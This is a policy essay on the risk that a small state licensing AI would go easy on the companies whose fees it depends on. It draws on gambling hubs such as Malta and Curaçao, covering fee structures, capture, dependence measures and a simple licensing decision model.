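# Licensing AI in a state whose economy depends on the licensees: lessons from online gambling hubs

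## How licensing hubs work, and what an AI licence would be

A licensing hub is a state or territory that licenses many companies whose customers mostly live elsewhere. The best-known hubs grew up around online gambling from the 1990s on. A betting company sets up in the hub, gets a licence there and accepts bets over the internet from people in other countries. The hub gets fees, some tax and sometimes many office jobs. The industry can be a significant part of a small economy. Gambling made up 6.3% of Malta's GDP in 2025, according to SBC News' *MGA* (2026).

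The hub's regulator therefore polices companies that help pay for public services at home, while most of the people whom lax policing would hurt live abroad. Some governments now require approval before a company may put certain AI systems into use. A small state that sold such approvals to companies worldwide would put its regulator in the same position, though no state is known to do so on any scale yet. The evidence comes from gambling hubs, with some from banking and crypto licensing, so any conclusions about AI are inferences.

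### Six gambling hubs

Curaçao, a Caribbean island of about 155,000 people within the Kingdom of the Netherlands, created its offshore licence in 1993. Four private companies held master licences and issued sub-licences until a law of December 2024 made a public regulator, the Curaçao Gaming Authority, responsible for licensing (Menary and Kunti, 2026, *The island that licenses illegal betting around the world*). The council of Kahnawake, a Mohawk territory near Montreal, founded a gaming commission in 1996, which has licensed online operators since 1999.

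Three hubs have constitutional ties to Britain. Gibraltar has licensed remote bookmakers since the late 1990s. Its government grants the licences, and a Gambling Commissioner supervises the holders. Alderney, a Channel Island with about 2,000 residents, set up a Gambling Control Commission in 2000. The Isle of Man passed its online gambling law in 2001 and left supervision to a statutory board, the Gambling Supervision Commission.

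In 2004, Malta joined the European Union and became the first member state to regulate online gaming, according to The Shift News' *How Malta's economy feeds off European gambling addicts*. The Malta Gaming Authority (MGA), a public body under the country's Gaming Act, regulates the industry.

### What a licensee pays

Most of a hub's income comes from sources other than a tax on bets. Malta's 5% gaming tax applies only to revenue from players located in Malta, according to the Maltese law firm GVZH Advocates in Chambers' *Gaming Law 2025* (2025). Malta therefore collects no gaming tax when a player in Austria loses money at a Maltese online casino. The licensee (the company holding the licence) pays a €5,000 application fee, a licence fee of €10,000 to €35,000, and a "compliance contribution" that depends on its revenue under the Maltese licence. It also pays salaries, office rent and 35%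 corporate tax, though shareholders can reclaim some or all of the tax once the company pays a dividend.

Curaçao's fees are simpler. According to Menary and Kunti, an operator pays €24,490 a year to the treasury and €22,960 to the regulator, €47,450 in total, and pays no separate tax on gaming revenue. For another €250, the operator can apply to add another web domain to its licence. Casino Guru, an online guide to casinos, counted 878 casino domains relying on Curaçao licences when the island had issued 617.

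Under these fees, Malta earns more when its licensees grow, while Curaçao earns more mainly when it has more of them. If strict regulation drives an operator away, Malta therefore loses far more when the operator is large than when it is small. In Curaçao, large and small operators pay the same annual fee.

### One licence, from application to renewal

Malta's procedure is the easiest to follow because the Malta Gaming Authority has published it in its *Application Process Guidance Note* (2023). The applicant must be a company incorporated in the EU or the wider European Economic Area. It applies for a licence either to offer games to players or to supply other gambling companies with essential systems, such as the software that decides a game's outcome. A company that runs casino games or takes the other side of its customers' bets needs at least €100,000 in share capital. The minimum is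 €40,000 for poker rooms, betting exchanges and games of skill.

The company files everything through an online portal. If documents are missing, it has a single sixty-day period to supply them before the MGA rejects the application. Directors, senior staff and beneficial owners (the people who actually own or control the company) each submit a personal declaration. The MGA then examines whether they are "fit and proper", and asks regulators in other countries what they know about them. It checks the source of the owners' wealth separately from the source of the money for this business, since an owner whose own wealth is legitimate may still be concealing someone else's investment. MGA analysts also review the business plan and financial forecasts.

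The technical stage comes last. Once the MGA has approved the system on paper, the company has sixty days to build it in a test environment. An outside auditor from an MGA-approved list then checks whether the system matches the company's description. If it does, the MGA issues a ten-year licence. (The Maltese government's own services page, *Gaming Licence* (2026), gives the term as five years; the MGA and GVZH Advocates both give ten.) The whole process usually takes three to six months.

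After launch the licensee undergoes compliance audits, files financial reports twice a year, and must notify the MGA within three working days when a significant shareholding changes hands. The regulator can fine the licensee, add conditions to the licence, or suspend or cancel it. Renewing the licence for another ten years costs a further €5,000. In 2025 the regulator received 38 applications for new licences and issued 19, and it received ten renewal applications and granted eight, according to the Malta Gaming Authority's *The MGA publishes its 2025 Annual Report and Financial Statements*. These figures are not success rates, since some of the decisions concern applications from the year before.

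The MGA lists four things it assesses at the application stage: fitness, business strategy, legal and operational readiness, and a correctly built system. The list does not include a licence from the countries where the customers live.

### Whose licence counts

The state that issues the licence is the home state, and the state where the customers live is the host state. A hub's business model depends on which of the two has authority over the operator.

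Under point-of-supply licensing, a company needs only the licence of the state it operates from. Under point-of-consumption licensing, it needs a licence wherever its customers are. Britain switched to point-of-consumption licensing in 2014, so a company that takes bets from people in Britain now needs a British licence, even if its staff and servers are in Gibraltar. Malta applies both rules. According to GVZH Advocates, a company needs a Maltese licence if it offers gambling from Malta, through a Maltese company, or to a person in Malta.

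A hub's licence is most valuable when it works as a passport, giving its holder the legal right to serve several countries with one country's licence. EU legislation creates such passports for banks and, more recently, for crypto companies, but it has never created one for gambling. Operators in Malta relied instead on the general freedom to provide services across the EU. They argued that it let them take customers in Germany before Germany offered licences for online casinos, and in Austria despite the state monopoly there. As The Shift News summarises the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a member state may restrict foreign gambling companies to protect consumers or prevent fraud, but it may not discriminate against operators from other member states, and the court has found fault with the German and Austrian monopolies on such grounds.

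Malta's passport was always contested, and Malta has defended it, most recently with a 2023 law, Article 56A, that lets its courts refuse to enforce some foreign judgments against licensees. The passport was still valuable. Baldacchino (2026), in *The development of Malta's online gaming industry from an EU perspective*, concludes that the industry gained substantially from EU membership, but that the gains depend on Malta continuing to adapt to EU and international norms.

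A Curaçao licence gives no express right to sell in any particular country, and other countries are not obliged to respect it. Licensees sell abroad anyway. Menary and Kunti describe Betfa, a Curaçao-licensed site where only people with an Iranian telephone number can register, although Iran punishes gambling with lashes. For a company like that, the licence is useful mainly because it makes the company look respectable.

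Under point-of-consumption licensing, the decision rests with a government that answers to the people at risk, but a company with customers in twenty countries needs up to twenty licences. Point-of-supply licensing avoids this duplication, but those people must then rely on a regulator whose government they cannot vote out.

### What capture is

The usual worry about such a regulator is regulatory capture, in which a regulator consistently favours the interests of the industry it regulates over those of the public it exists to protect.

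The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps competitors out is worth a great deal to each of a few companies and costs each voter very little, so the companies lobby and the voters do not notice. Politicians then supply the rule in exchange for votes and money. Stigler had in mind licences that protect the people already in a trade, whereas a hub's licensees want cheap entry and light supervision. But the imbalance he described is, if anything, worse in a hub, because most of the people harmed are not voters there.

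In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the editors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss found that people used the word "capture" too loosely. They define it more strictly, as regulation that consistently or repeatedly favours the industry's interest over the public's because the industry intended and acted to bring this about. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show more than leniency. They have to say what the public interest was and show that the industry moved policy away from it. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak when the industry has diluted the rules but they still do some good.

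Their test is hard to apply in a hub because there are two publics, residents and foreign customers. A Maltese regulator that is lenient with casinos might serve Maltese residents rather well and Austrian gamblers badly. If only residents count, much of what critics complain about in hubs is a government looking after its own people at the expense of others, not capture. But the MGA's stated mission includes protecting minors and vulnerable players, and doesn't limit this to people who live in Malta. It seems fair to hold a regulator to the public it has named, which would include foreign customers.

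A regulator can be captured even if its staff are honest. They may sincerely believe that what is good for the licensees is good for the island, because they have heard little else for years. Bribery, by contrast, is a crime that may involve only one official, who takes money to approve an application while colleagues do their jobs properly.

A regulator that is willing to enforce the rules may still have too few staff to do it. Menary and Kunti's sources put the staff of Curaçao's regulator at fewer than 30, not counting outsourced technical work, for 617 licences. The MGA has around 170 for a little over 300 online licences. A staff as small as Curaçao's will miss a lot of breaches. In practice, unwillingness and understaffing are hard to separate, because a government that wants light supervision can get it by keeping the regulator small. What a regulator does about breaches it already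 knows of is probably the better clue, since acting on those takes fewer staff than finding them.

### Four channels of dependence

Dependence is the share of a state's income, jobs or regulator's budget that comes from its licensees. A dependent regulator can still be strict, so dependence differs from capture, which describes how a regulator behaves. Licensees' money and presence can influence a regulator through four channels, each of which puts pressure on different people.

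Fees and taxes from licensees go into the general budget, so ministers have less to spend when a licensee leaves. They can put pressure on the regulator through appointments, legislation or a telephone call.

**The regulator's own budget.** A regulator funded by licence fees loses income when it revokes a licence. Curaçao splits its fee between the treasury and the regulator, so each revoked licence costs the treasury €24,490 a year and the regulator €22,960.

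**Jobs.** Licensees employ people who vote and spend money locally. The Shift News puts direct employment in Maltese gambling at over 13,000. Curaçao shows that a hub can collect fees without getting the jobs. Its 2024 law was meant to make licensees employ staff on the island, but the regulator has postponed that requirement until April 2027. When Menary and Kunti visited addresses linked to one large operator, they found trust offices with nobody from the company available.

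**Personal ties.** In a small population, the regulator, the minister, the company's lawyer and the company's landlord may well have been at school together. Specialists are also scarce, so the same few people end up working for both regulators and companies. David Gonzi, whose father was Malta's prime minister when the country began licensing online gaming, held shares in an investment firm linked to the gambling sector, The Shift News reports. Mario Galea, who once headed Malta's regulator and co-wrote its 2004 rules, now has a company that supplies technology and expertise to Curaçao's regulator. The company says it has no part in licensing decisions. Ties like these don't prove anything about any particular decision. They are also the hardest of the four channels to measure, because budgets and employment tables don't record them.

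The pressure can also be formal. In the Malta Gaming Authority's *Annual Report 2025*, the chair, Ryan Pace, says the authority has a "dual role" as regulator and as adviser to the government on the industry's long-term sustainability. This makes the same people officially responsible for policing the licensees and for thinking about how to keep them. Many regulators advise ministers, and there is a case for it, since they know the industry best.

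### What an AI deployment licence would be

An AI deployment licence is official permission that the law requires a company to obtain before putting an AI system into use or offering it to the public. An authority can refuse the licence, or restrict or withdraw it later. Many AI laws impose duties, such as publishing or reporting information, without requiring permission to deploy. Those laws do not create a licensing system, however heavy the duties are.

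California's permits for driverless vehicles fit the definition best. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) overhauled the system in April 2026, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the steps. A manufacturer must test first with a safety driver on board and then without one before it can apply to deploy commercially. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe. To carry paying passengers, it needs a second authorisation from the state's utilities commission, as California DMV (2021) noted when it issued deployment permits to Waymo and Cruise.

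Few companies have reached the last stage. In autumn 2026, California DMV (2026) listed 26 companies with permission to test with a safety driver, six with permission to test without one, and four with permission to deploy: Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox. The permissions are narrow. Mercedes-Benz, for example, may operate only in daytime, on listed freeways and highways, at up to 40 miles an hour.

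The DMV also uses its powers after granting a permit. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV had already restricted the company over similar incidents in May. From 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state until the company can show that they recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles (Popa 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other markets. The Teamsters union also opposes the regime, and sued to have the new rules repealed days before the DMV issued the first permits to test driverless trucks (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

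California's permit for self-driving cars is what would be called a point-of-consumption licence in gambling, because the cars and the people they might hit are in the state that issues it. A small island could not sell Waymo the right to drive in California, and permit fees are tiny relative to California's economy, so the state faces little of the pressure that a licensing hub does.

China's rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) resemble a licensing system. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. This is formally a filing, but in practice officials examine the service and can hold it back until they are satisfied. The measures cover services offered to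 the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is, so they too regulate at the point of consumption.

The European Union's AI Act is the more relevant case for concerns about hubs because it combines a passport with a weaker form of approval. The Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which are safety components of regulated products or systems for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. The provider may then sell it across the Union.

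For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own system. Springlex, a site that reproduces EU legislation, has the full clause. Outside biometrics, the procedure for listed uses involves no notified body, the Act's term for an outside assessor authorised by a member state. The provider declares "on its sole responsibility" that the system complies, according to the annex reproduced in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*. Nobody grants permission, so this is not a licence. Some biometric systems do need an outside assessor, as do some products that already required one under other laws, and for these the procedure is much closer to a licence.

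The European Commission's *Article 43* generally lets the provider of a biometric system choose any notified body to assess its system. A company could therefore choose an assessor in whichever member state suited it and sell in all the others. Assessors might compete on speed and leniency, and a small member state might come to value the business they bring, though this is conjecture. Outside assessment covers a small part of the field, and the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

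They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July as the date that law took effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards providers are to judge their systems against were not ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of them.

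American state laws on the most capable AI models fall well short of licensing, because developers in California, New York and Illinois can release a model without anyone first approving it as safe enough. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York has opened a register of the developers concerned, but registration does not mean the state has approved their models. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and goes furthest, requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises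 the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

A federal bill would come closer to a licence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would bar developers of advanced systems from deploying them unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

Malta founded a Digital Innovation Authority in 2018 to certify blockchain software and other new technology, and the authority later extended its certificates to AI. The certificate is a voluntary mark of quality, so a company can sell AI from Malta without it. As of December 2026, neither Malta nor any other small state is known to draw a significant part of its income from licensing or certifying AI.

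## Measuring how much a state depends on its licensees

Five figures measure how much a state depends on its licensees: the industry's share of the economy, of tax revenue and of jobs; the share of the regulator's budget that licensees pay; and the share that comes from the largest licensee and the largest five. For Malta, the first four can be calculated at least roughly, and they range from about 1% to 100%, so anyone who says a state is or isn't dependent needs to specify which figure they mean.

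### The industry's share of the economy

Economists measure an industry's size by its gross value added, the value of what it sells minus what it buys from other businesses. If an online casino keeps €10 million of its players' stakes and spends €6 million on software, advertising and office rent, it adds €4 million. Turnover would overstate the casino's contribution to a hub's economy, because much of the €6 million may go to suppliers abroad.

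Malta's gambling companies generated €1,422.0 million in value added in 2025, which is the 6.3% of the economy given earlier. The Malta Gaming Authority also gives a wider figure of 8.2%, which includes indirect value added from the business that gambling companies bring to Maltese law firms, landlords, recruiters and other suppliers. The wider figure probably overstates what Malta would lose if the industry left, since some of those suppliers would find other clients.

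The Isle of Man depends on gambling about twice as much by this measure. Online gambling made up roughly £830 million, or 14.2%, of its £5.84 billion GDP in 2023-24 (Manx News, 2026). That share is down from 21.1% in 2017-18 (Manx Radio, *e-Gaming continues to be the largest sector*) and 15.7% in 2021-22 (Isle of Man Government, *National Income*). Online gambling was the island's largest sector in 2017-18, but insurance is now larger.

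Figures for Gibraltar are rougher. Ministers and the industry usually put gambling's share of GDP at 25% to 30%, which would make Gibraltar the most dependent of the four.

No comparable share is available for Curaçao, but its licence fees give an estimate of what the state and regulator receive. If the full €47,450 a year were paid on all 617 licences, the fees would total about €29 million, or around 1% of the island's GDP. This excludes what trust offices and law firms earn from the licence holders.

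### Why the published shares for Malta differ

Published estimates of gambling's share of Malta's economy range from 6.3% to more than 15%. The Shift News uses 12%, while SBC News (2025) cites the regulator's figure for 2022, €1.5 billion or about 9.6%. Most of the variation comes from the year chosen and what statisticians count as part of the industry.

According to Baldacchino, the share rose from 2% in 2004 to almost 14% during the pandemic, then fell to about 7% in 2024. The collapse of tourism probably contributed to the peak, since it shrank the rest of the economy while people kept gambling at home. Citing a figure from those years as current would overstate the industry's share by roughly a factor of two.

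The official 6.3% covers only companies classified under "gambling and betting" (code 92 in NACE, the EU's list of industries). It leaves out companies that supply software and other systems to gambling operators, which fall under a different code but held more than half of Malta's online licences (171 of 302) at the end of 2025. It also includes some gambling businesses that the MGA does not license.

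Activity has also shifted from the gambling code to the programming code (62). In the National Statistics Office's *Impact of the gaming industry on Malta's economy*, Keith Borg, the office's director of economic statistics, dates this shift to about 2022. He puts the two codes together at more than 15% of value added. But the programming code also covers software companies that have nothing to do with gambling, so 15% is too high for the industry, while 6.3% is too low.

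Revisions add some noise. The Malta Gaming Authority's *MGA Interim Report 2025* gave 6.5% for the first half of the year, while the full-year figure was 6.3%. The fall from €1.5 billion in 2022 to €1,323.6 million in 2023 is harder to explain. Some of it may be due to companies changing codes or statisticians revising old estimates, but it's impossible to tell how much from the totals alone.

The choice of figure has had political consequences. The case for Article 56A, Malta's law on foreign judgments against licensees, rests partly on the claim that enforcing such judgments would devastate the economy. The Shift News reports that argument with the 12% figure, but the argument is about half as strong if the figure is 6.3%.

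### Tax revenue

Counting only what the gambling regulator collects can make a hub's tax dependence look negligible. The MGA collected €82.4 million in 2025 in licence fees, compliance contributions, levies and consumption tax. Online companies paid €38.2 million of this, and casinos, the national lottery and other premises in Malta paid the rest. The total is about 1% of the government's projected tax income for 2026, which SBC News reports as €7.8 billion, and the online part is about half a percent.

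Those percentages leave out corporate tax, which is probably the larger payment. In *Fiscal Developments in 2025*, a paper from Malta's central bank, Pace (2026) estimates that companies paid income tax worth 7.1% of GDP in 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 5.3%. Total government revenue was 34.8% of GDP, so this tax made up about a fifth of it. She attributes the recent rise mostly to companies registered in Malta that do most of their business overseas.

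Many gambling companies fit that description, but so do other firms, and the published figures do not separate them. The National Statistics Office divides income tax receipts between financial companies, other companies and households, so casinos and drug exporters are counted together. Gambling's share of Maltese tax is therefore above 1%, but nobody outside the tax authority can tell by how much.

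Malta's Fiscal Advisory Council, an independent watchdog, thinks the wider reliance on such companies is risky. According to The Shift News' *Malta's finances too dependent on international low tax regime, says fiscal watchdog* (2026), taxes on income and wealth now provide more than 43% of government revenue, up from roughly 25% in 2000. The council warned that the companies behind the recent surge could relocate, or lose their reason to be in Malta if global tax rules change.

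The Isle of Man has the opposite problem, because online gambling makes up a large share of its GDP but yields little tax. Its Treasury raised £19.98 million from the industry in one year through income tax, National Insurance and gambling duty, according to 3FM's *Government made £20 million from online gambling*. That is about 2.4% of the £830 million the industry contributes to GDP, though the two figures may not cover the same year. The government spends more than £1 billion a year, so these taxes cover less than 2% of its spending.

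Most companies on the Isle of Man pay no tax on their profits. Company income made up 61.1% of the economy in 2021-22, and personal income only 30.4%. GDP includes profits that a Manx casino sends to shareholders elsewhere. Isle of Man Today's *National income falls again as GDP drops for a second year* notes that the Treasury cautions against reading GDP as a measure of residents' prosperity. The industry's 14.2% share of GDP therefore overstates what the Manx public would lose if it left.

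### Jobs

The MGA estimates that Malta's licensees employed 15,039 people on the island at the end of 2025, about 5% of the workforce. Adding suppliers' staff brings the total to around 19,150, or 6.5%. The figure usually quoted for Gibraltar is about 3,500 jobs, more than a tenth of all jobs there.

The job count overstates the electoral pressure on Maltese ministers, because 76.2% of the staff who work on the online business that the MGA licenses are not Maltese, and foreigners cannot vote in Malta's general elections. Maltese landlords and shopkeepers do vote, however, and would notice if their tenants and customers left.

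The headline jobs figure also doesn't show whether the jobs depend on the licence. In 2025 the number of active player accounts on MGA-licensed sites fell from 39.7 million to 13.8 million, which the MGA attributes mainly to new rules abroad and to operators' changing licensing strategies. Employment at the licensees nevertheless rose by 4.8%. Almost 4,000 of the employees worked on activities licensed elsewhere or for related companies. Malta still depends on the gambling companies, but less on its own licence, so it might lose fewer jobs if the regulator withdrew a licence than the headline figure implies.

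### The regulator's budget and its largest payers

Licensees pay practically all of the Malta Gaming Authority's budget, but that share is misleading on its own. *Financial Statements 2025* (2026) shows revenue of €84.3 million and running costs of €14.3 million, with €69.2 million going to the government. The authority could lose about five-sixths of its income and still cover its costs. Losing licensees would reduce the treasury's income long before it left the regulator short of money, so the ratio of fee income to running costs is useful alongside the budget share.

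The concentration of a state's licensing income matters as much as the total. If 300 companies each pay an equal share, the state loses little income by revoking any one licence. If one company pays a third, revoking its licence means cutting services or raising taxes.

The MGA's accounts don't list its largest payers. Online companies paid an average of about €130,000 each in 2025, but the top five's share can't be worked out from that average. The accounts also mention a cap on online companies' compliance contributions, so the largest licensee's share of fees must be smaller than its share of the business. To measure the state's dependence, one would need the shares of corporate tax, jobs and fees that come from the largest licensee and from the five largest.

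Counting companies can also be misleading, because 47 of the MGA's online licensees hold group licences that cover another 145 entities. Counting groups is better, since a group's owners decide whether all its companies stay or leave. Curaçao charges a flat fee, so each licensee contributes 0.16% of fee revenue and the top five contribute 0.8%, unless one group holds many licences.

### Ireland, California and Anguilla

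Several states already depend on technology companies in ways other than licensing. Ireland is the clearest case of concentration. It collected €23.8 billion in corporation tax in 2023, about 27% of all its tax revenue, and the Revenue Commissioners reported that ten corporate groups paid 52% of that corporation tax. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council found that three groups paid about a third of the tax between 2017 and 2021. The tax authority doesn't name them, but economists generally think they include Apple and Microsoft. Some of the other large payers are drug companies, so the top-ten share overstates Ireland's dependence on technology companies.

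California's dependence comes through its residents' income tax. Employees of AI and chip companies receive part of their pay in shares, owe income tax when the shares become theirs, and owe more if they later sell at a profit. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in 2024 that share-based pay at a handful of large technology companies accounted for roughly a tenth of the income tax that employers withheld. This revenue rises and falls with the stock market. After the dot-com crash, the state's income from stock options and capital gains fell by about two-thirds within a year. Permit fees, such as the one Waymo pays for its driverless cars, don't include this revenue and so understate California's financial stake in such companies.

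Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean with about 16,000 people, owns the internet suffix .ai. The BBC reported in 2025 that the government had earned 105.5 million East Caribbean dollars (about US$39 million) from .ai domain names in 2024, or 23% of its revenue. By 2025 customers had registered more than 850,000 names. Losing any one customer would not matter to Anguilla, but it could lose much of the income at once if .ai names went out of fashion, and the top-five share would not measure that risk. The island sells names without judging what their owners do with them, so its regulator does not face the kind of conflict that a licensing hub's regulator does.

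Building AI infrastructure has had a small effect on the United States economy so far. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that data-centre construction had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the construction money goes on imports, which add nothing to American GDP. A small state that hosted AI companies would also have to subtract imports from the spending it counted, and they would probably make up a larger share, because small economies import more of what they use.

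### When a self-interested state grants a licence

These figures describe how much a state could lose. Whether the prospect makes its regulator lenient is an empirical matter, which the next section takes up, but a simple rule helps to show what to look for. Suppose a state cares only about its own interest. It grants a licence when

B > f × d × L

Here B is the revenue the state expects from the licensee, f is the chance that the licensee fails seriously, d is the chance that people trace the failure to the licence, and L is what the state then loses. L might include other licensees leaving, banks refusing to deal with the hub's companies, or other countries blocking its licences. The rule has the same form as economist Gary Becker's account of crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment.

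The rule leaves out H, the harm that a failure does to people abroad. Suppose B is €20 million, f is 0.1, d is 0.5 and L is €300 million. The expected cost to the state is 0.1 × 0.5 × €300 million, or €15 million, which is less than B, so the state grants the licence. It would do so even if a failure caused €1 billion of harm abroad. The expected harm would then be 0.1 × €1 billion, or €100 million, five times the state's own revenue.

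Now suppose that foreign journalists and regulators get better at tracing failures, and d rises to 0.8. The expected cost to the state becomes €24 million, so it refuses the licence, as it would for any d above two-thirds. The applicant hasn't changed, and the state cares no more about foreigners than before.

Better tracing works only on a state with a reputation to protect. Suppose a hub already has a bad name and would lose only €50 million from another scandal. Its expected cost is €2.5 million, which would rise to only €5 million if exposure were certain, so the hub grants the licence either way. In the example, better tracing can change the outcome only if L exceeds €200 million.

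The rule also gives the highest chance of serious failure, f, that each state would accept in an applicant, which is B / (d × L). With d at 0.5, the state with €300 million to lose refuses anyone above about 13%, while the state with €50 million to lose accepts applicants up to 80%. If applicants can choose between the two, the riskiest will end up in the second state, and its reputation will probably get worse.

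Dependence can raise both B and L. B is larger when a state earns more from each licensee, and L is larger when the state has a big, reputable industry, because one scandal could drive away many other companies. Malta would risk far more by tolerating a crooked casino than a state with no gambling industry would. High dependence can therefore be a reason to be strict, as long as no single company accounts for much of it.

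### What a few very large licensees do to the rule

The effect of concentration can be worked out from the same rule. Let one licensee pay a share s of the state's licensing revenue, and suppose a scandal would drive away a fraction q of the revenue from all the others. Measured as shares of total revenue over the same period, B is then s and L is q × (1 − s). The state grants the licence when

s / (1 − s) > f × d × q

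If f is 0.1 and d is 0.5, as before, and q is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.01. The state then refuses an applicant that would pay less than about 1% of the state's licensing revenue and accepts an equally dangerous one that would pay more.

At these odds, the state would lose more revenue by acting against a licensee that pays 30% than by leaving it alone. Even if a scandal drove away every other company, the expected loss would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 70%, or 3.5% of revenue, compared with a certain loss of 30% if the state forced the licensee out. The state could still be strict with small companies, so its refusal statistics might look impressive even if it left the company it depended on most unchecked.

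A flat-fee hub such as Curaçao loses only 0.16% of its fees by refusing one licence. On the same invented odds, it would still refuse only if a scandal cost it more than about 3% of its other fee income. A scandal might not cost that much, since licensees who chose the hub for its light checks may stay when one of them misbehaves.

Applying this to AI is entirely inference, and the result depends on what a hub licenses. Many companies make hiring tools or customer-service systems, so a state that licensed those might have hundreds of modest payers, as Malta does. Only a few companies build the most capable models. A small state that licensed them would probably rely on a few large payers, more like Ireland, and by the rule above it could hardly afford to refuse any of them.

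### Which term a safeguard changes

Each kind of safeguard affects a different part of the rule. The last column gives the point at which the state in the original example would refuse, with everything else unchanged.

| Term | Safeguards that change it | The state refuses when |
|---|---|---|
| B, revenue from the licensee | Separating the decision from the fees; limiting how much of the state's income one company supplies | B, as the decision-maker counts it, falls below €15 million |
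| d, chance of tracing the failure to the licence | Public registers, incident reports, inspection by foreign regulators | d rises above two-thirds |
| L, the state's loss | Grey-listing, loss of a passport, blocking by host states | L rises above €400 million |
| H, harm abroad | Making the home state pay compensation | It must pay more than 5% of H |

Vetting applicants and supervising them afterwards can reduce f, the chance that a licensee fails. If supervision cuts f from 0.1 to 0.02, the state's expected cost falls to €3 million, so it grants the licence even more readily. But the expected harm abroad also falls, from €100 million to €20 million. A state that follows the rule has little reason to pay for supervision when most of the benefit goes to foreigners.

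An authority above the state can change the decision more directly, because it can count H in full. In the original example, it would refuse because the expected losses of €115 million (€15 million to the home state and €100 million abroad) exceed the €20 million of revenue.

The rule treats the state as one person, but a minister who faces an election next year may enjoy B now and leave L to a successor. It also assumes the state knows f, when the applicant usually knows far more about its own risks.

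For AI, the gap between L and H may be the most serious difficulty, because a state cannot lose more than it has. Malta's whole economy produces about €23 billion a year, and an AI system used across many countries could in principle do more damage than that. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) describes the same problem for private companies, which have too little reason to prevent harm if they cannot pay for all of it. AI failures may also be harder to trace. If a licensed model is part of another company's product, someone harmed by that product may never learn which state approved the model, and d will be low however much the state has to lose.

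## Whether dependence makes a regulator lenient

The decision rule B > f × d × L weighs the revenue from a licensee (B) against the state's loss from a scandal (L), but the rule alone doesn't show which matters more in practice. Writers on small states disagree about this. Studies of banks and shell companies, and the history of four gambling regulators, provide some evidence about who is right.

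### The finance curse

The pessimistic case comes largely from Jersey, a Channel Island whose main business is offshore finance. According to Tax Justice Network's *Twenty reasons to shrink your financial centre* (2019), John Christensen, a former economic adviser to the island, developed the idea with Nicholas Shaxson, a writer on oil-rich states. They called it the "finance curse", after the "resource curse" that afflicts many countries that depend on oil or minerals. The argument, as summarised in SPERI's *The finance curse as a new grand narrative*, is that in both cases the dominant sector crowds out the others.

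The crowding out matters for regulation because it removes people who might object to the finance sector. Finance pays the best wages, so it hires the accountants and lawyers who could otherwise have staffed a sceptical regulator. As other industries shrink, nobody is left with both the money and the motive to lobby against finance. A politician who criticises the sector then seems to attack everyone's livelihood, and a company can get a rule changed just by mentioning that it might leave.

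In the 1990s, for example, the accounting firms Price Waterhouse and Ernst & Young wanted to limit their partners' liability for bad audits, which British law didn't then allow. They paid for the drafting of a suitable law and took it to Jersey, whose legislature passed it in 1996. Neither firm moved there. Critics, including Christensen, think the threat of moving helped push Britain into passing a similar law in 2000.

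*The Finance Curse* (Christensen, Shaxson and Wigan, 2016) applied the argument to Britain and its oversized financial sector. The argument is about damage at home, and Tax Justice Network says the harm tax havens do to people elsewhere is not strictly part of the finance curse. For a gambling hub, the argument explains why residents and ministers might give in to the industry.

### Delaware and the value of a good name

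The optimistic case comes from Delaware, another small state that earns revenue by offering its law to outsiders. An American company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and the law of the state it chooses governs how its managers must treat its shareholders. Delaware has less than a third of a percent of the country's population, yet by 2002 it was the legal home of half the publicly traded companies, which pay it an annual franchise tax.

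Delaware's business of chartering companies started out much as the gambling hubs did. *Why Charters* (2025) describes how a group of boosters, some of them lawyers who hoped to make money as local agents for companies, got the state's 1899 corporation law passed. They modelled it on a New Jersey law that had already attracted companies. Both states wanted the tax revenue and the work that chartering brought.

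Romano (1985), in *Law as a Product*, argued that this dependence is a reason to trust Delaware. A company choosing where to incorporate worries that the state will change the rules once it has moved in. A large state with many sources of income could do that and lose little if companies left. Delaware would lose far more, because the franchise tax supplied roughly a sixth of its taxes in the decades before she wrote. It has also invested in specialist judges and a long body of case law, which would be worth little if the companies went. Its constitution makes the rules harder to change by requiring a two-thirds vote in both houses to amend the corporation law.

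The gambling hubs make the same argument about themselves. Nevada's gaming statute declares that the industry's success "is dependent upon public confidence and trust", and gives this as the reason for strict regulation. One of the stated objectives of Alderney's regulator is to protect the island's reputation as a first-tier gambling jurisdiction. But such declarations are easy to make, and a lenient regulator would make them too.

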